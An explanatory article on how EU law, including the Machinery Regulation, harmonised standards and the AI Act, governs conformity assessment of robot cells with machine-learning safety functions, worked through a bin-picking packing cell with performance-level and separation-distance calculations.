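# What notified bodies can certify about learned robot controllers under EU law

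## How a robot gets its CE mark and what a learned controller is

A company that sells a robot in the European Union must first declare that the machine meets EU safety law, and show this by marking it with the letters CE. For most machinery, the company does its own checking. For a short list of products, it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products before they go on sale. From 20 January 2027, that list will include certain machine-learning systems that protect people from moving machinery. Notified bodies will then have to assess software that nobody wrote line by line, and specialists disagree about how much such an assessment can establish.

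The running example is a factory packing cell in which a robot arm picks mixed parts out of a bin and sets them in trays. A learned policy, a neural network trained on examples of the task, decides how the arm moves. A camera above the cell feeds another neural network that detects people, and the arm slows down when someone is near. A laser scanner at floor level, which is a conventional sensor, sweeps a beam across the floor and measures the distance to whatever it hits. If anything comes inside a fixed boundary, the scanner triggers a stop, whatever the policy has commanded. The cell has no fence, and workers walk up to it several times a shift to swap trays.

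### The law, the standards and the mark

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety goals and leaves most of the engineering open. One of these goals, which Annex III lists as essential health and safety requirements, is that a fault in the hardware or logic of a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. The requirement doesn't specify how many sensors to fit or how reliable a relay has to be. Such details come mainly from European standards, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. For pressure vessels, for instance, EU law requires adequate strength and suitable safety factors in a few sentences, while the main standard on how to design, weld and inspect one runs to more than 1,200 pages, as Dassa notes in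 *Standards and Safety* (2026).

A harmonised standard is one that a European standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request and that the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets the standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. Manufacturers may instead rely on other specifications, including their own, but must then explain in more detail how the product complies, according to *Conformity assessment*, an EU guidance page for businesses.

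The manufacturer also assesses the risks, designs the machine to reduce them, compiles the technical documentation, carries out the conformity assessment or has a notified body do so, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the mark. The European Union's *CE marking* guidance explains that no central EU office grants permission. The manufacturer is responsible for the whole product, including parts that other firms supplied. In the packing cell, the arm, the camera system and the scanner might come from three companies. An arm sold without a tool or a task is normally "partly completed machinery", which carries no CE mark under the Machinery Regulation. The firm that joins the pieces into a working cell and sells it under its own name is the cell's manufacturer and signs the declaration.

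So the mark is a company's statement about its own product at the moment of sale. ECC Belgium's *European product safety*, a consumer advice page, warns that the logo neither indicates government approval nor guarantees safety. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) called the system "not watertight" and counted an average of 800 CE products a year that had to leave the European market because they were unsafe or unhealthy. That figure shows that unsafe products can carry the mark, but it reveals little about robots because it covers everything from toys to contact lenses and comes without a total for comparison.

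### Notified bodies

Industrial robots as such do not need a notified body. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the product categories that require special procedures, including vehicle lifts, portable chainsaws, certain metal presses and devices that detect the presence of people, but it does not list robot arms. Manufacturers assess unlisted products themselves, and they may also do so for many listed products if they follow suitable harmonised standards in full.

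The new entries cover machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and show what the Regulation calls "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The packing cell's camera system may qualify. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a French account of the changes EU legislators made to the law in July 2026, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects machine safety. It is less clear whether the camera system must go to a notified body, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving".

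Each member state has a notifying authority that vets candidate bodies and arranges for their monitoring. When the authority approves a candidate, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which is why these bodies are called notified bodies. The Commission and the other states have two weeks to object if the candidate holds an accreditation certificate and two months otherwise. The Commission then gives the body an identification number and lists it in NANDO, a public database. The number must appear next to the CE mark on products that went through a procedure involving that body.

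The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays for the assessment. The European Commission describes the work as a service to manufacturers in an area of public interest. Those two roles can conflict, and the Machinery Regulation has several rules to limit the conflict. A notified body may not tie the pay of its managers or assessors to the number of assessments or their results, and it may not offer consultancy that conflicts with its independence. A manufacturer that wants a design examined must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere. A body that refuses a certificate must inform its national authority and share relevant information with other bodies that assess similar products. These rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor, but the body's fees still come from the companies it judges, and a company that found one body too strict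 can take its next product to another.

In an EU type-examination, the notified body studies the technical documentation, examines a specimen of the product and runs tests or has a laboratory run them. If satisfied, it issues a certificate for that type, valid for at most five years. In the certificate, the body states that the type complies with the applicable essential health and safety requirements, and lists any standards the manufacturer applied and any conditions it has attached. In its instructions to manufacturers, the European Commission describes such certificates as indicating what the body has verified.

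That is narrower than "safe", because the requirements apply to the conditions the manufacturer has foreseen and to foreseeable abnormal situations. A certificate for a packing cell therefore doesn't apply if the buyer uses the arm to hand tools to people. Under Annex III, if the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the machine has to come as close to it as possible. A buyer should also check who issued the certificate, because some certification bodies sell "voluntary certificates" for products outside the field for which a member state designated them. According to the EU's guidance, these have no legal value as proof of compliance.

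### Safety functions and performance levels

Much of an assessor's work on a control system concerns its safety functions. EU law defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure to eliminate or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. The scanner's stop in the packing cell clearly meets this definition. The policy that moves the arm does not, at least on its own, because it does the packing and so creates the hazard from which the other systems protect people.

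Whether the camera's slow-down is a safety function is less clear, and depends on where the manufacturer draws the scanner's boundary. Suppose the arm needs 0.8 seconds to stop from full speed and 0.3 seconds when it is already moving slowly. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 1.3 metres while the fast arm stops, and about half a metre while the slow one does. If the boundary allows for the fast arm, the cell takes up more floor space and is interrupted more often, but the arm stops in time even when the camera system misses someone. It is then arguable whether slowing down is a safety function at all. If the boundary allows only for the slow arm, the cell is more compact, but a missed detection can injure a worker.

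A safety function also has to be reliable enough for the risk. The usual standard for machine controls, ISO 13849-1, grades safety functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range of average dangerous failures per hour. BSI (2023), the British standards body, describes a dangerous failure as one that prevents a safety function from operating when required or makes it less likely to operate. IDEC, a maker of industrial components, gives the range for level a as between one failure per 100,000 hours and one per 10,000 hours. The table restates the standard's ranges per million hours and shows what each upper limit means for a machine that runs continuously.

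| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | At the upper limit, one failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1 year |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 years |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 years |

These figures are averages over many machines and don't predict how long a single scanner will last. The manufacturer determines the required level from how badly someone could get hurt and how likely that is. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a German manual on the standard, gives worked examples of circuits for safely limiting a drive's speed and for manually resetting a robot cell, both of which reach level d.

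The grade applies to the whole chain from sensor to motor. For the scanner's stop, the designer adds up the failure rates of the scanner, the safety logic that reads its signal and the circuit that removes power from the drives. If those rates are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 per million hours, the total is 0.6, which falls in the band for level d. If each rate were 0.4, each part alone would still fall in that band, but the total would be 1.2 and the function would drop to level c.

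That sum includes only random failures, such as a contact welding shut or a transistor failing. Hauke and colleagues separate these from systematic failures, such as mistakes in the specification or the design, which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures can remove. The standard gives no hourly rate for systematic failures. Designers have to reduce them through disciplined development and build in measures to limit the effects of those that remain. Hauke and colleagues question what use even the best failure figures are if someone has overlooked a basic point.

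Suppose the network in the packing cell's camera system fails to detect a worker crouching behind a tray. No component has broken, and the same image would produce the same miss tomorrow. That looks like a systematic failure, and a failure rate calculated from the camera's electronics would not include it.

The manual also covers how to separate safety functions from ordinary ones. Safety signals must always have priority, and a designer may never combine signals with a logical "or" where the result releases a dangerous movement. In the packing cell, the arm may therefore move only while the scanner's circuit permits it, whatever the learned policy outputs. The scanner, its logic and the power cut-off form a conventional safety layer, meaning sensors, logic and limits that have no learned part and can stop or restrict the robot regardless of what the learned software commands.

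### What makes a controller learned

An engineer writes the rules for a programmed controller. For example, one line of code might limit the arm to 250 millimetres a second if the scanner detects an object within two metres. A reviewer can read that line, find the requirement it came from and test what happens at 1.99 and 2.01 metres. This kind of software fits the Machinery Regulation's definition of source code, which is written in a programming language so as to be unambiguous and understandable to humans.

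A learned controller is software that turns sensor readings into robot decisions or movements and whose behaviour comes from training on data. It usually contains a neural network, which is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations governed by adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. The parameters start at roughly arbitrary values. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Developers choose the data, the structure of the network and the measure of error, but they do not write a rule for, say, what a person looks like. Anyone can read the finished parameters, but no single one corresponds to "person" in the way that a line of code corresponds to a speed limit. Developers can then fix the parameters, which gives a frozen model,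 or let them keep changing in use.

Learned controllers do different jobs, so an assessor checks different things in each. Learned perception turns sensor data into a description of the scene, such as "person, three metres away, left of the bin". Developers commonly train it on images that people have labelled with the right answers. This makes its errors countable, because each test image either contains a person or does not. The network typically gives a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the score counts as a detection. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer people, but the arm slows down more often for objects mistaken for people, such as a coat on a hook.

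A learned motion policy turns sensor readings into movement commands many times a second. Developers may train it on recordings of a human operator guiding the arm through the task, or let it practise in simulation and reward the attempts that succeed. There is often no single correct movement to train it on, because a part can be picked up in many acceptable ways. Each movement also changes what the sensors report next, so a small error can carry the arm into positions that the training data never covered. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a review of the risks of AI in physical machines, discusses the "reality gap", in which models trained purely in simulation often fail to behave as intended in the real world.

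Vision-language-action models map camera images and a written or spoken instruction to movement. They work like the language models behind chatbots, which repeatedly predict the next token, a small chunk of text, except that some of their tokens stand for pieces of images or movements of the robot. Users can ask for a task in ordinary words, so no one can list in advance everything the robot may be asked to do. Perlo and colleagues point to a kind of error that comes with this flexibility, in which the model misidentifies an object in view and then produces a plausible but unsafe plan around it.

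The packing cell has a narrower policy that only fills trays. If its manufacturer replaced that policy with a vision-language-action model, a worker could tell the arm to put the blue parts on the left, and the range of movements to consider would be much wider. The scanner would still stop the arm at the same boundary, and the distance would still be sufficient if the new model could not move the arm faster or lift heavier loads than the manufacturer had allowed for.

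## What EU law requires of learned safety functions

Annex I, Part A, of the European Union's Machinery Regulation has two entries for machine-learning systems that a notified body must assess. Item 5 covers safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". Item 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of the same kind that have not been placed on the market separately, and it applies "in respect only of those systems". Specialists dispute whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving.

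Suppose the camera system in the packing cell does count. If a supplier sells it as a finished product for detecting people, it is a safety component, and item 5 requires the supplier to take it to a notified body. If the firm that builds the cell trained the network itself, item 6 applies and that firm must go to the notified body. The notified body assesses only the camera system, while the manufacturer assesses the arm, the gripper and the learned policy. The machinery notified bodies confirmed this reading in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), a collection of short guidance sheets on their agreed common practice.

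The laser scanner is in Part B of the same annex, as a protective device that detects people. Its maker does not need a notified body if it follows suitable harmonised standards in full. This exemption does not apply to products in Part A, as the Commission reminded member states and industry in April 2026 (European Commission, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026).

A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one of four further conditions. Two of these fit machine learning well: a lack of harmonised standards, and uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technologies. The Commission can move a category to Part B, or remove it altogether, by delegated act, which is a binding rule it adopts under powers a law gives it. It must consider accident data when it does so, but it will probably have little such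 data on learned safety functions for some years. The minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) record the European standards organisations' remark that few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems.

### The three procedures

Article 25(2) lets the manufacturer choose among three procedures. EU type-examination followed by internal production control is the obvious choice for a product made in series.

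The notified body receives an application, the technical documentation and access to a specimen. The documentation contains the risk assessment, drawings, test reports, instructions and a list of the standards applied. If sensor data control the safety-related operations, the documentation must also describe, where appropriate, the system's "general characteristics, capabilities and limitations", its data, and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated it. A supplier could arguably satisfy this with a summary of its training images. The Machinery Regulation does not expressly entitle the notified body to the images or the network's parameters, and it mentions source code only for requests from national authorities. But a body that cannot judge the design from a summary can ask for more, and can refuse the certificate if the manufacturer hasn't shown that the type complies.

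The body then checks that the specimen matches the documentation. If the manufacturer followed a harmonised standard, the body tests whether it applied the standard correctly. If not, the body has to establish whether the manufacturer's own solution meets the essential health and safety requirements. Most of the hard questions about a learned detector fall into this second case, and the Regulation does not specify how many test images are needed or what rate of missed people is acceptable.

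The notified body writes up its work in an evaluation report and signs the certificate. Apart from its obligations to the authorities, it may release the report only with the manufacturer's agreement. The buyer of a packing cell may therefore see a certificate for the camera system without learning how the system was tested. The manufacturer then works alone to make sure that each unit matches the certified type, affix the CE mark and sign the declaration of conformity.

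Under full quality assurance, the notified body examines the company more than the product. It receives the documentation for one model of each category the company intends to make, together with the written policies and procedures of its quality system. These policies and procedures must cover design, testing, manufacture, records and staff qualifications. An audit team visits the premises, and at least one member must have experience of assessing the technology. The team reviews the model documentation to see whether the company can identify the applicable requirements and carry out the necessary checks itself.

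The notified body then issues a reasoned decision on the quality system. Afterwards it carries out periodic audits and may also make unannounced visits, during which it may test products. For the maker of the camera system, the audit would cover how the company collects images, decides that a network is good enough and approves its release. That could reveal careless habits that a test of one specimen would miss, but the body might never test the network used in the camera above the packing cell.

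Unit verification suits machines built as one-offs, as many robot cells are. The notified body receives documentation for the individual machine, carries out or commissions tests, issues a certificate for those tests and puts its identification number on the machine. If no harmonised standard or common specification exists, the Machinery Regulation leaves the body to "decide on the appropriate tests". The minimum list of documents for this procedure omits the description of data, development and validation that the other two procedures include. The documentation must still make an assessment possible, so a body could insist on seeing that description.

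### What Annex III demands of learned control

Under all three procedures, a machine must meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III. Most of these apply to any machine. Legislators added several with learning systems in mind, but worded them so broadly that what they require depends largely on interpretation.

The first concerns the risk assessment, which must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale and that would come from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. If the camera network went on learning from images of the factory, the manufacturer would have to consider how this might affect its ability to recognise people. The network might, for example, get better at spotting the regular staff in their blue overalls and worse at spotting a visitor in a grey coat. For changes nobody intended, section 1.2.1 on control systems separately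 forbids the machine's parameters from changing in an uncontrolled way where this could lead to a hazardous situation.

The same section requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may modify settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". A camera system could therefore keep adapting to the light in the factory, but it could not lower its sensitivity to people to keep the arm moving. This is difficult to enforce in a neural network, because adjusting the parameters to improve performance in dim light may also change what the network recognises as a person. Instead of letting the network change itself in the cell, the manufacturer could collect images during use, retrain the network elsewhere and test the result before installing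 it, which is easier to defend.

Section 1.2.1 also requires that errors in the logic of a control system not lead to hazardous situations. If a missed person counts as such an error, no known camera network can meet this requirement alone, since all of them miss someone eventually. The packing cell could meet it with a scanner boundary that allows for the arm at full speed, because a miss would then be harmless. With the tighter boundary, the manufacturer would have to argue that a miss is not an error of logic, or rely on the general rule that a machine need only approach an objective that the state of the art cannot fully meet. The second argument would be hard to make for this cell, because a larger boundary would solve the problem.

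Three further requirements in section 1.2.1 apply to self-evolving control systems that work, by design, with "varying levels of autonomy".

The control system must not cause the machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space". Conventional limits on the position of each joint can keep the arm inside a fixed volume whatever the learned policy commands. Keeping the arm to its task is harder, because it could throw a part across the tray instead of packing it and never leave the permitted volume. Limits on speed and gripper movements would help, but the manufacturer first has to define the task precisely enough for someone to check it. This seems feasible for the narrow packing policy. For a vision-language-action model that accepts spoken instructions, the definition would have to exclude most of what the model can do.

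This requirement covers control systems generally, so it can apply to both the camera system and the policy that moves the arm. But under item 6, the notified body assesses only the embedded safety system. If the policy performs no safety function, the manufacturer alone decides whether the policy stays within its task.

The machine must also record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year after collection. The data may be used only to demonstrate conformity after a national authority makes a reasoned request. The European Union's legislators did not specify what to record. Suppose the camera system makes ten decisions a second. Storing 100 bytes for each, enough for the time, the detection score and the resulting command, would fill about 32 gigabytes in a year of continuous operation. Storing a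 200-kilobyte image as well each time would take about 63 terabytes. An investigator could learn from the small log that the network found nobody at 10.42, but would need the images to check whether somebody was there. Keeping every image would also mean keeping a year's footage of the staff at work. A manufacturer could compromise by storing images only from just before each scanner stop, when the camera has probably missed someone.

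A separate log must record interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, and must run for five years after each upload.

Finally, it must be possible "at all times to correct" the machine so as to maintain its inherent safety. A neural network has no faulty line of code to rewrite, so correcting the machine has to mean restoring an earlier version of the network, retraining it, changing the detection threshold, or switching the network off and running the arm permanently at low speed. Only the last option is both quick and predictable, and it works only if the designers gave the cell a conventional way to limit the arm's speed. The phrase "at all times" suggests that a manufacturer who needs six weeks to retrain a network should provide a fallback like this in the meantime.

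Other parts of Annex III apply to learned controllers less directly. Section 1.1.9 requires protection for software and data that are critical for compliance, and evidence of any intervention in the installed software. For a learned detector, this should include the parameter file, since replacing that file replaces the detector. Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to respond appropriately to people and communicate "what it is going to do and why". A robot arm could show its next movement by projecting it onto the floor, but truthfully explaining why a learned policy chose that movement is much harder.

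### Machinery leaves the main part of the AI Act

Until July 2026, these requirements were supplemented by the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including many that protect people from a product's hazards. Its Annex I lists product laws in two sections. Products under Section A laws must meet the high-risk requirements directly. For products under Section B laws, such as aircraft, legislators write equivalent requirements into the sector's own law.

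The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. Under the new Article 2(2) of the AI Act, only a few provisions still apply to high-risk AI in machinery:

- Article 6(1), which determines when an AI system in a product is high-risk. The same regulation revised the definition of "safety component" on which this depends.
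- Article 60a, under which member states may allow tests in real-world conditions before sale. In a country with such a scheme, the packing cell's manufacturer could try out the camera system on a working factory floor, under a plan agreed with the authority.
- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and deal with transition and review.
- Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments known as regulatory sandboxes, but only in so far as the machinery rules have taken over the high-risk requirements.

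The Commission must bring about that takeover through delegated acts that amend Annex III of the Machinery Regulation and apply by 2 August 2028. The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also reflect four further articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

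The last of these duties, incident reporting and quality management, will be awkward to carry over into Annex III, because they apply to companies and the annex covers the design and construction of products. The Commission will have to phrase them as requirements on machinery or extend the annex beyond its purpose.

The Commission also has less time than the date suggests. Parliament and the Council of member states each have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend the period by two more. To allow the full four months, the Commission would have to consult experts from the member states and then send Parliament and the Council its text by about 2 April 2028. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a draft.

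### What a notified body assesses before August 2028

Items 5 and 6 apply from 20 January 2027 regardless. Until the delegated acts take effect, which could happen before the deadline, a notified body assesses a learned safety function against the current Annex III. It has no mandate to apply the AI Act's high-risk requirements as such.

For the camera system, the notified body would examine the risk assessment, the effect of missed detections, the protection of the software, the recording of decisions and how the manufacturer can correct the system. No separate rule requires the manufacturer to show that its training images represent the people who will work near the arm. A good assessor would ask for this evidence anyway, since the technical documentation has to describe the data, and a network trained only on standing adults may well miss someone crouching. But without an explicit rule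 on data, an assessor who didn't ask would be harder to fault.

During this period, compliance with harmonised standards written for the AI Act can give a presumption of conformity with the corresponding machinery requirements. But manufacturers can't wait for such standards. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised them to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to take account of the state of science and technology to limit their liability.

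Some products will carry certificates from two regimes. Certificates issued under the old Machinery Directive remain valid until they expire, but the product must still meet any new requirements that apply to it. The European Commission's April 2026 minutes describe a supplementary certificate for these new requirements, which can cover AI safety, cyber safety or both. A supplementary certificate does not mean that the whole machine has been examined again.

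Official guidance may make notified bodies' decisions more uniform. According to the Machinery Experts Group's *Machinery Regulation Editorial Group* (2025), the group revising the Commission's guide to the law includes representatives of industry, trade unions, consumers, notified bodies and standards organisations. One of its subgroups deals with AI. The Commission wanted the guide ready by 20 January 2027. The guide will not be binding and cannot add requirements to those in Annex III.

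### What is left of recommendation CNB/M/00.514

While machinery was still in Section A, it was unclear who would check a learned safety function against the AI Act. Ireland asked at the April 2025 expert meeting whether machinery and AI would need two different notified bodies. The European Commission replied that work was ongoing and it could give no definitive answer. A working group of machinery notified bodies then drafted recommendation for use CNB/M/00.514, which the expert group endorsed on 7 November 2025.

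The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery concluded that one notified body would be enough. Citing Article 43(3) of the AI Act, it stated that a machinery notified body that handled items 5 and 6 would be "entitled to control" whether a high-risk AI system met the Act's technical requirements. The body would have to satisfy four paragraphs of the Act on the independence and competence of assessors, but it would not need full designation under the Act.

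Since machinery moved to Section B, Article 43(3) no longer applies to it. The article's new wording covers products under Section A laws, and it is not among the provisions that still apply to Section B. The recommendation therefore can no longer support a check against the AI Act, and a notified body would have no legal ground to refuse a certificate solely because the manufacturer had broken the Act's rules on training data. The four paragraphs about assessors no longer apply to machinery bodies either.

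These bodies still do not need designation under the AI Act, now for the simpler reason that they no longer have anything to assess in machinery under that Act. Regulation 2026/1744 added a list of codes that member states use to specify which AI systems a body may examine, and the list has no code for machinery. If machinery had stayed in Section A, these bodies would have had to apply for designation by 28 January 2028 to assess high-risk AI, because the same regulation sets that deadline for notified bodies under Section A laws.

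The notified bodies do not seem to have revised the sheet. Their collection from May 2026, two months before the change in the law, contains revision 02, endorsed in November 2025. The expert group had provisionally scheduled its next meeting for 22 October 2026, but no later revision appears to be public. Notified bodies apply these sheets as general guidance, which can't preserve a power that the legislators have removed. It would still be sensible to withdraw or rewrite the sheet before January 2027, because a manufacturer who reads it today will prepare for the wrong assessment. Once the delegated acts apply, machinery bodies will again check requirements on data and human oversight, this time because Annex III contains them.

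### The case for the move, and against it

The argument for the move is that two laws covered the same hazard in different words. Both required a risk assessment, technical documentation, protection against tampering and records of what the system did. The maker of the camera system would have had to check, for each duty, whether satisfying one law also satisfied the other. With a single set of requirements in Annex III, the maker can write one file in terms its engineers already use. According to EUROGIP, the benefit is that the manufacturer avoids separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

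The move saves less than a whole assessment. Article 43(3) already folded the AI Act's requirements into the product's own assessment, and under CNB/M/00.514 the same body could have checked both. The AI Act also let companies build its risk and quality management into systems they already had. The move removes the work of reconciling two texts, which is a worthwhile saving, particularly for a small firm without a legal department.

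CECE (2025), which represents makers of construction equipment, had joined FEM, EGMF and CECIMO in asking for the Machinery Regulation's own AI and cybersecurity provisions to be postponed. The legislators did not postpone items 5 and 6. Even so, Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy reported, in a paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, that industry had received the new act well.

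Regulation 2026/1744 moved machinery out of Section A, but it also postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Those requirements would therefore not have applied to the packing cell any sooner if machinery had stayed in Section A. The postponement, rather than the move, is the main reason workers lack the AI Act's protection until then.

The objection becomes much stronger if the Commission is late. The new law does not bring the AI Act's requirements back into force for machinery if the delegated acts are not ready. Parliament and the Council can reject a text they find too weak, but they can't amend it, and rejecting it near the deadline would leave machinery with no AI-specific rules beyond those already in Annex III. This gives the Commission considerable freedom to decide what it means to "reflect" a requirement. But the law requires a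 level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and a court could hold the Commission to that.

Testing bodies have reason to worry about expertise. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have staff who know the relevant types of AI system and data, while the Machinery Regulation requires competence only in general terms. The Commission cannot use its new power to add a more specific staffing requirement, because that power covers only Annex III, which sets requirements for products, not notified bodies. A national authority can still refuse to designate a body that has no one who understands neural networks, but whether it does will depend on how strictly it interprets the general rule.

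For trade unions, the most significant loss may be Article 26 of the AI Act, which obliges employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. Article 26 is not among the provisions that the delegated acts must reflect, and it would hardly fit there, since Annex III of the Machinery Regulation binds whoever designs the machine, not the factory that buys it. EU law on health and safety at work separately requires employers to consult workers about new technology, so the staff around the packing cell would still have some protection. But that duty doesn't mention AI, and an employer who regards the camera as just another sensor may not think to consult them about it.

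## The view that only the conventional safety layer should be certified

The simplest way to deal with a learned controller is to leave it out of the safety case, the documented argument that a machine is safe enough. On this view, an assessor checks only that the conventional safety layer can stop the packing cell's arm in time, which engineers already know how to check, and nobody needs to judge how well the policy moves the arm.

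The clearest statement of this view is in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at a Fraunhofer institute in Stuttgart, used a camera and a neural network to track workers around two factory cells in normal production. The network only helped propose a size for the scanner's protective field, and a safety engineer then reviewed the proposal. The network stayed outside what the researchers call the "safety-rated signal path". They argue that a tracking error could make the proposal worse but "cannot degrade the safety of the cell". The two companies let them install the camera only on that condition.

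Standards writers have made this approach possible without saying that it is the only acceptable one. The introduction to ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), the standard for complete robot cells, allows the safety functions for shared workspaces to be in the robot, in a separate protective device, or in both. No robot maker seems to have defended the view in public, although most already sell robots with the necessary safety functions. Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, who convenes the ISO working group on industrial robot safety, told The Robot Report that the standards needed updating because automation was advancing quickly, but that is not an argument for or against certifying learned controllers.

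### Why leave the policy out

Certifying only the safety layer is attractive mainly because the safety argument needs no assumptions about the policy. The safe-distance calculation already assumes that the arm is moving straight at the worker at the highest speed the safety layer allows. A badly trained policy can't move the arm more dangerously than that, and neither can a hacked one, provided the attacker can't reach the safety layer.

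Even if the policy constantly swung the arm at people, random faults would let it hit someone no more often than the stop function failed. At performance level d, that is less than once in a million hours.

Certifying only the conventional safety layer also makes the assessor's work finite. A technician can measure stopping time in an afternoon. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety equipment, explains that the manufacturer takes the highest of ten measurements. No one has a comparable test for whether a policy will keep clear of people in every arrangement of parts, trays and light. The manufacturer can also retrain the policy every week without repeating the measurements, as long as the arm's top speed, load and reach stay the same.

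### Limits on speed, position and force

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished cell. Part 1 became a European standard, CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), in March 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compared both parts with their 2011 editions and found that the design chapter of Part 1 had roughly tripled in length, with far more detail on safety functions that run in software.

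A safety-rated speed limit runs in its own loop, separate from the policy. Sensors measure the angle of each joint. A safety controller uses these angles to calculate the arm's speed, and triggers a stop if the speed exceeds the limit. Position limits use the same measurements to keep the arm inside a fixed volume. Another function limits stopping distance by keeping the arm slow enough to stop within a set length. Because these limits are numbers stored in software, the 2025 edition also calls for a checksum, a short code that shows whether anyone has changed the settings.

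Most industrial robots must perform these functions at level d. Level b is enough for the standard's Class I robots, whose arms weigh at most 10 kilograms, push with at most 50 newtons and move at no more than 250 millimetres a second. The packing arm is much too fast for that class. The 2011 edition also prescribed an architecture in which no single fault could disable a safety function. According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robot controls supplier KEBA, manufacturers may now use a different architecture if the calculated failure rate is low enough.

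Even a simple speed limit has to account for movement of the robot's base. If the packing arm rode on a rail moving at 1 metre a second, a limit of 2 metres a second relative to its base would allow 3 metres a second relative to a worker. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, a trade article on the revision, notes that robot makers must now tell the firms that build cells how to apply the speed limit when the base moves.

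Where contact is acceptable, the designer can limit force instead of distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) outlines how to convert a limit on collision energy into a limit on speed. Suppose a part of the body can tolerate a brief force of 280 newtons and gives way like a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. The most energy it can absorb is the force squared divided by twice the stiffness, or about 1.6 joules. If the arm and the body part behave like a single moving mass of 8 kilograms, the arm reaches that energy at about 0.6 metres per second. ISO 10218-2 lists limits on force and pressure for 29 regions of the body.

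### Keeping the arm and the worker apart

The packing cell's arm is too fast for safe contact, so its manufacturer has to keep people at a distance. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must slow down as a person approaches and stop before they can touch. In the two factory cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, the permitted speed rises in a straight line from zero at the inner boundary to normal speed at the outer one. They note that a safety assessor can easily follow such a simple rule.

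ISO 10218-2:2025 puts the calculation of the distance in Annex L, which is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. The formula comes from an older specification, ISO/TS 15066. It adds up how far the person walks, how far the robot travels before it starts braking, how far it travels while braking, how far a person can reach past the sensor before it detects them, and two margins for measurement error. ISO 13855:2024, the general standard on placing safeguards, groups much the same quantities into four terms. In Pilz's notation:

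S = (K × T) + DDS + SM + Z

K is the person's speed, normally 1.6 metres a second for walking. T is the time from detection to standstill. DDS is the allowance for reach, and Z covers measurement error and effects such as weakening brakes. SM is the distance the danger point itself moves towards the person:

SM = (v₀ × T) − (d/2 × tₘ²) + (a/2 × tₛ²)

Here v₀ is the arm's speed at detection, d is its deceleration, tₘ is the braking time, a is any acceleration still possible before braking starts, and tₛ is the response time of the safety controls.

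For the packing cell, suppose that full speed is 2 m/s and the brakes decelerate at 2.5 m/s², which gives the stopping time of 0.8 seconds used earlier. The scanner and its logic need another 0.1 seconds, so T is 0.9 seconds. If the speed limit rules out further acceleration, SM is 2 × 0.9 − 1.25 × 0.64 = 1 metre. The allowance for reach is large because the scanner is at floor level and detects the worker's ankle, and the worker's hand may be more than a metre ahead of the ankle. The table uses 1.2 metres for reach and 0.1 metres for measurement error.

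| Metres | Full speed (2 m/s) | Slow (0.75 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's walk, K × T | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| Reach, DDS | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Measurement error and similar, Z | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Distance from the edge of the arm's permitted space** | **2.74** | **1.94** |
| Arm's own movement, SM | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| **Distance from the arm itself** | **3.74** | **2.13** |

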